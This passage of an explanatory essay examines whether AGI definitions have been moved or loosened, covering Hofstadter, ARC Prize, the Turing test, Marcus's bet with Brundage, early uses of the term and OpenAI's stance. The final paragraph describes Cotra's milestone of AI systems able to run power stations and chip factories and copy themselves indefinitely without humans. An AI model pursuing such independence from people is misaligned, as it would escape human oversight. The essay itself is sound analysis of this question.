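Douglas Hofstadter once thought that unbeatable chess required general intelligence. He later dropped this criterion, and the way Deep Blue worked justified the change.

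ARC Prize added criteria by releasing harder tests as scores rose. Its refusal to call Astra an AGI did not add another criterion, because the foundation says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI.

The apparent change in standards for the Turing test mostly reflects different people holding different criteria. Scientific American treats the quiet reaction to GPT-4.5's pass as a sign that standards had shifted, but most of the people who were unimpressed in 2025 had never promised to accept a pass. Metaculus had already asked for a much harder, two-hour version in 2020. A journalist who compares one person's criterion in an old book with another person's objection in today's news may mistake their disagreement for a change in standards.

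The same article mentions a friend who argued that people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. They might well have at first, which is some evidence that popular expectations were lower then. But first impressions are a poor test, since some people mistook ELIZA for a human. The judgment of people in 1995 after a month of using the model at work would be more informative.

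### Forrester's charge against Marcus

Forrester accuses independent critics of moving the threshold for AGI towards superintelligence, and gives Marcus as its example. Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares an AI with a well-educated adult. According to Forrester, he "then shifted the debate" to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

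Marcus and Brundage published their bet on December 30, 2024, more than nine months before the joint definition appeared in October 2025, so Marcus did not write harder criteria after a model had met that definition. No model is yet known to have met it.

Marcus had also referred to his ten tasks from the start. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on a physics forum, quotes his first reaction to Astra, that he hoped to see whether it could make progress on any of them. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any. A few days later he estimated that Astra might manage one or two.

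Forrester is right that the bet requires more than the joint definition does. Marcus answered Huang with the ten tasks, the harder of two standards he had endorsed, and the comparison would have been fairer if he had also asked how Astra would do on the easier one. But choosing the harder standard is different from changing a criterion because a machine has met it.

### What did AGI mean in 2010?

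In one forum discussion, a participant argued that language models were already what people in 2010 would have recognised as AGI, and that people had since changed the definition. Another replied that for this to be true, there must have been a generally accepted definition in 2010 that was clear enough to test and that current models meet. He had looked for one in early sources and had not found one.

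The history of the term supports his doubts. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, but few people noticed. According to Huxiu, a group of researchers including Shane Legg chose it as a book title around 2002. They wanted to revive the field's original ambition, because "AI" had come to include chess programs and spam filters. The term clearly distinguished AGI from narrow AI but didn't provide a test for it. When the book came out in 2007, its editors, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, admitted that general intelligence was not a fully defined term. They loosely described AGI as AI that understands and controls itself to a reasonable degree and can learn to solve problems unknown to it when it was created.

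Other sources from the period don't provide one agreed test either. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence was exact but impossible to calculate. The participant who had searched the literature thought the clearest common definition was a system that could learn any job a human can do, which is close to Nilsson's employment test. Current language models have not met that standard.

His opponent then explained that she had used "AGI" differently, to mean a mind that could play chess, talk about chess, get bored with it and change the subject, and that could reason fluently about a vast range of topics. She would have called a system that beats specialists in their own fields weakly superhuman. Hofstadter had imagined a very similar chess player in 1979, so she had not invented this idea to suit language models. It is reasonable to say that recent models meet her definition, or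 nearly do.

The two participants therefore had different criteria, both with some basis in earlier writing. The evidence doesn't show that the field abandoned an agreed test when models passed it. People who demand expert performance in every occupation also can't claim that AGI has always meant that.

### Definitions that became easier

Criteria for AGI can also become easier to meet. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* At least one of these tasks, greasing a car, requires a body. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that AGI first included physical tasks and that most of the field later settled on narrower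 definitions. These are easier for a language model to meet because it has no body.

Leaving out physical tasks can be sensible, and Marcus and Brundage announced that they were doing so in their bet before anyone knew the result. Dropping a requirement only after finding that the favoured model can't meet it is less sensible. Gordon came close to this when he acknowledged that people often expect continual learning from an AGI, then applied the label to models without it. His term for them, "minimum viable AGI", at least makes it clear that he has lowered the requirement.

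OpenAI has loosened its position in a different way. Its charter still defines AGI in a way that a critic could use to show that Astra falls short. But once OpenAI and Microsoft had removed the AGI clause from their agreement, Brockman could welcome people to the AGI era with few consequences for the company. Diario TI reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, which means they can each interpret his claim differently and nobody can show that it is wrong.

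Huxiu draws the opposite conclusion from the lack of agreement, arguing that the dispute would have ended if a system had really crossed the threshold. This is not convincing, because a dispute over a definition shows very little about what a machine can do. People who expect AGI to do every job and people who expect only fluent conversation would still disagree about a system that could converse fluently but not do every job.

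Todd is more concerned about what happens if a loose definition becomes popular. Many people expect AGI to transform the economy and science. If they hear that it has arrived but see little change in their lives, they may conclude that it was never important and be unprepared for more capable systems. Gordon predicted almost the opposite, that announcing AGI would alarm people into acting. One of his readers feared that people would instead be underwhelmed and pay less attention to the next warning. All three wanted people to take AI more seriously, but none had evidence about how the public reacts.

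Cotra avoids the term where she can, because she thinks it "practically begs to be watered down". She proposes instead a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population. AI systems would reach it if they could maintain their power stations and chip factories, and keep making copies of themselves indefinitely, even if every human suddenly died. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years. It would be very hard to claim early, since today's systems plainly could not do it. But nobody could run the test directly, so judges would have to infer the answer from how much of the work in mines, factories and power stations still needed people.
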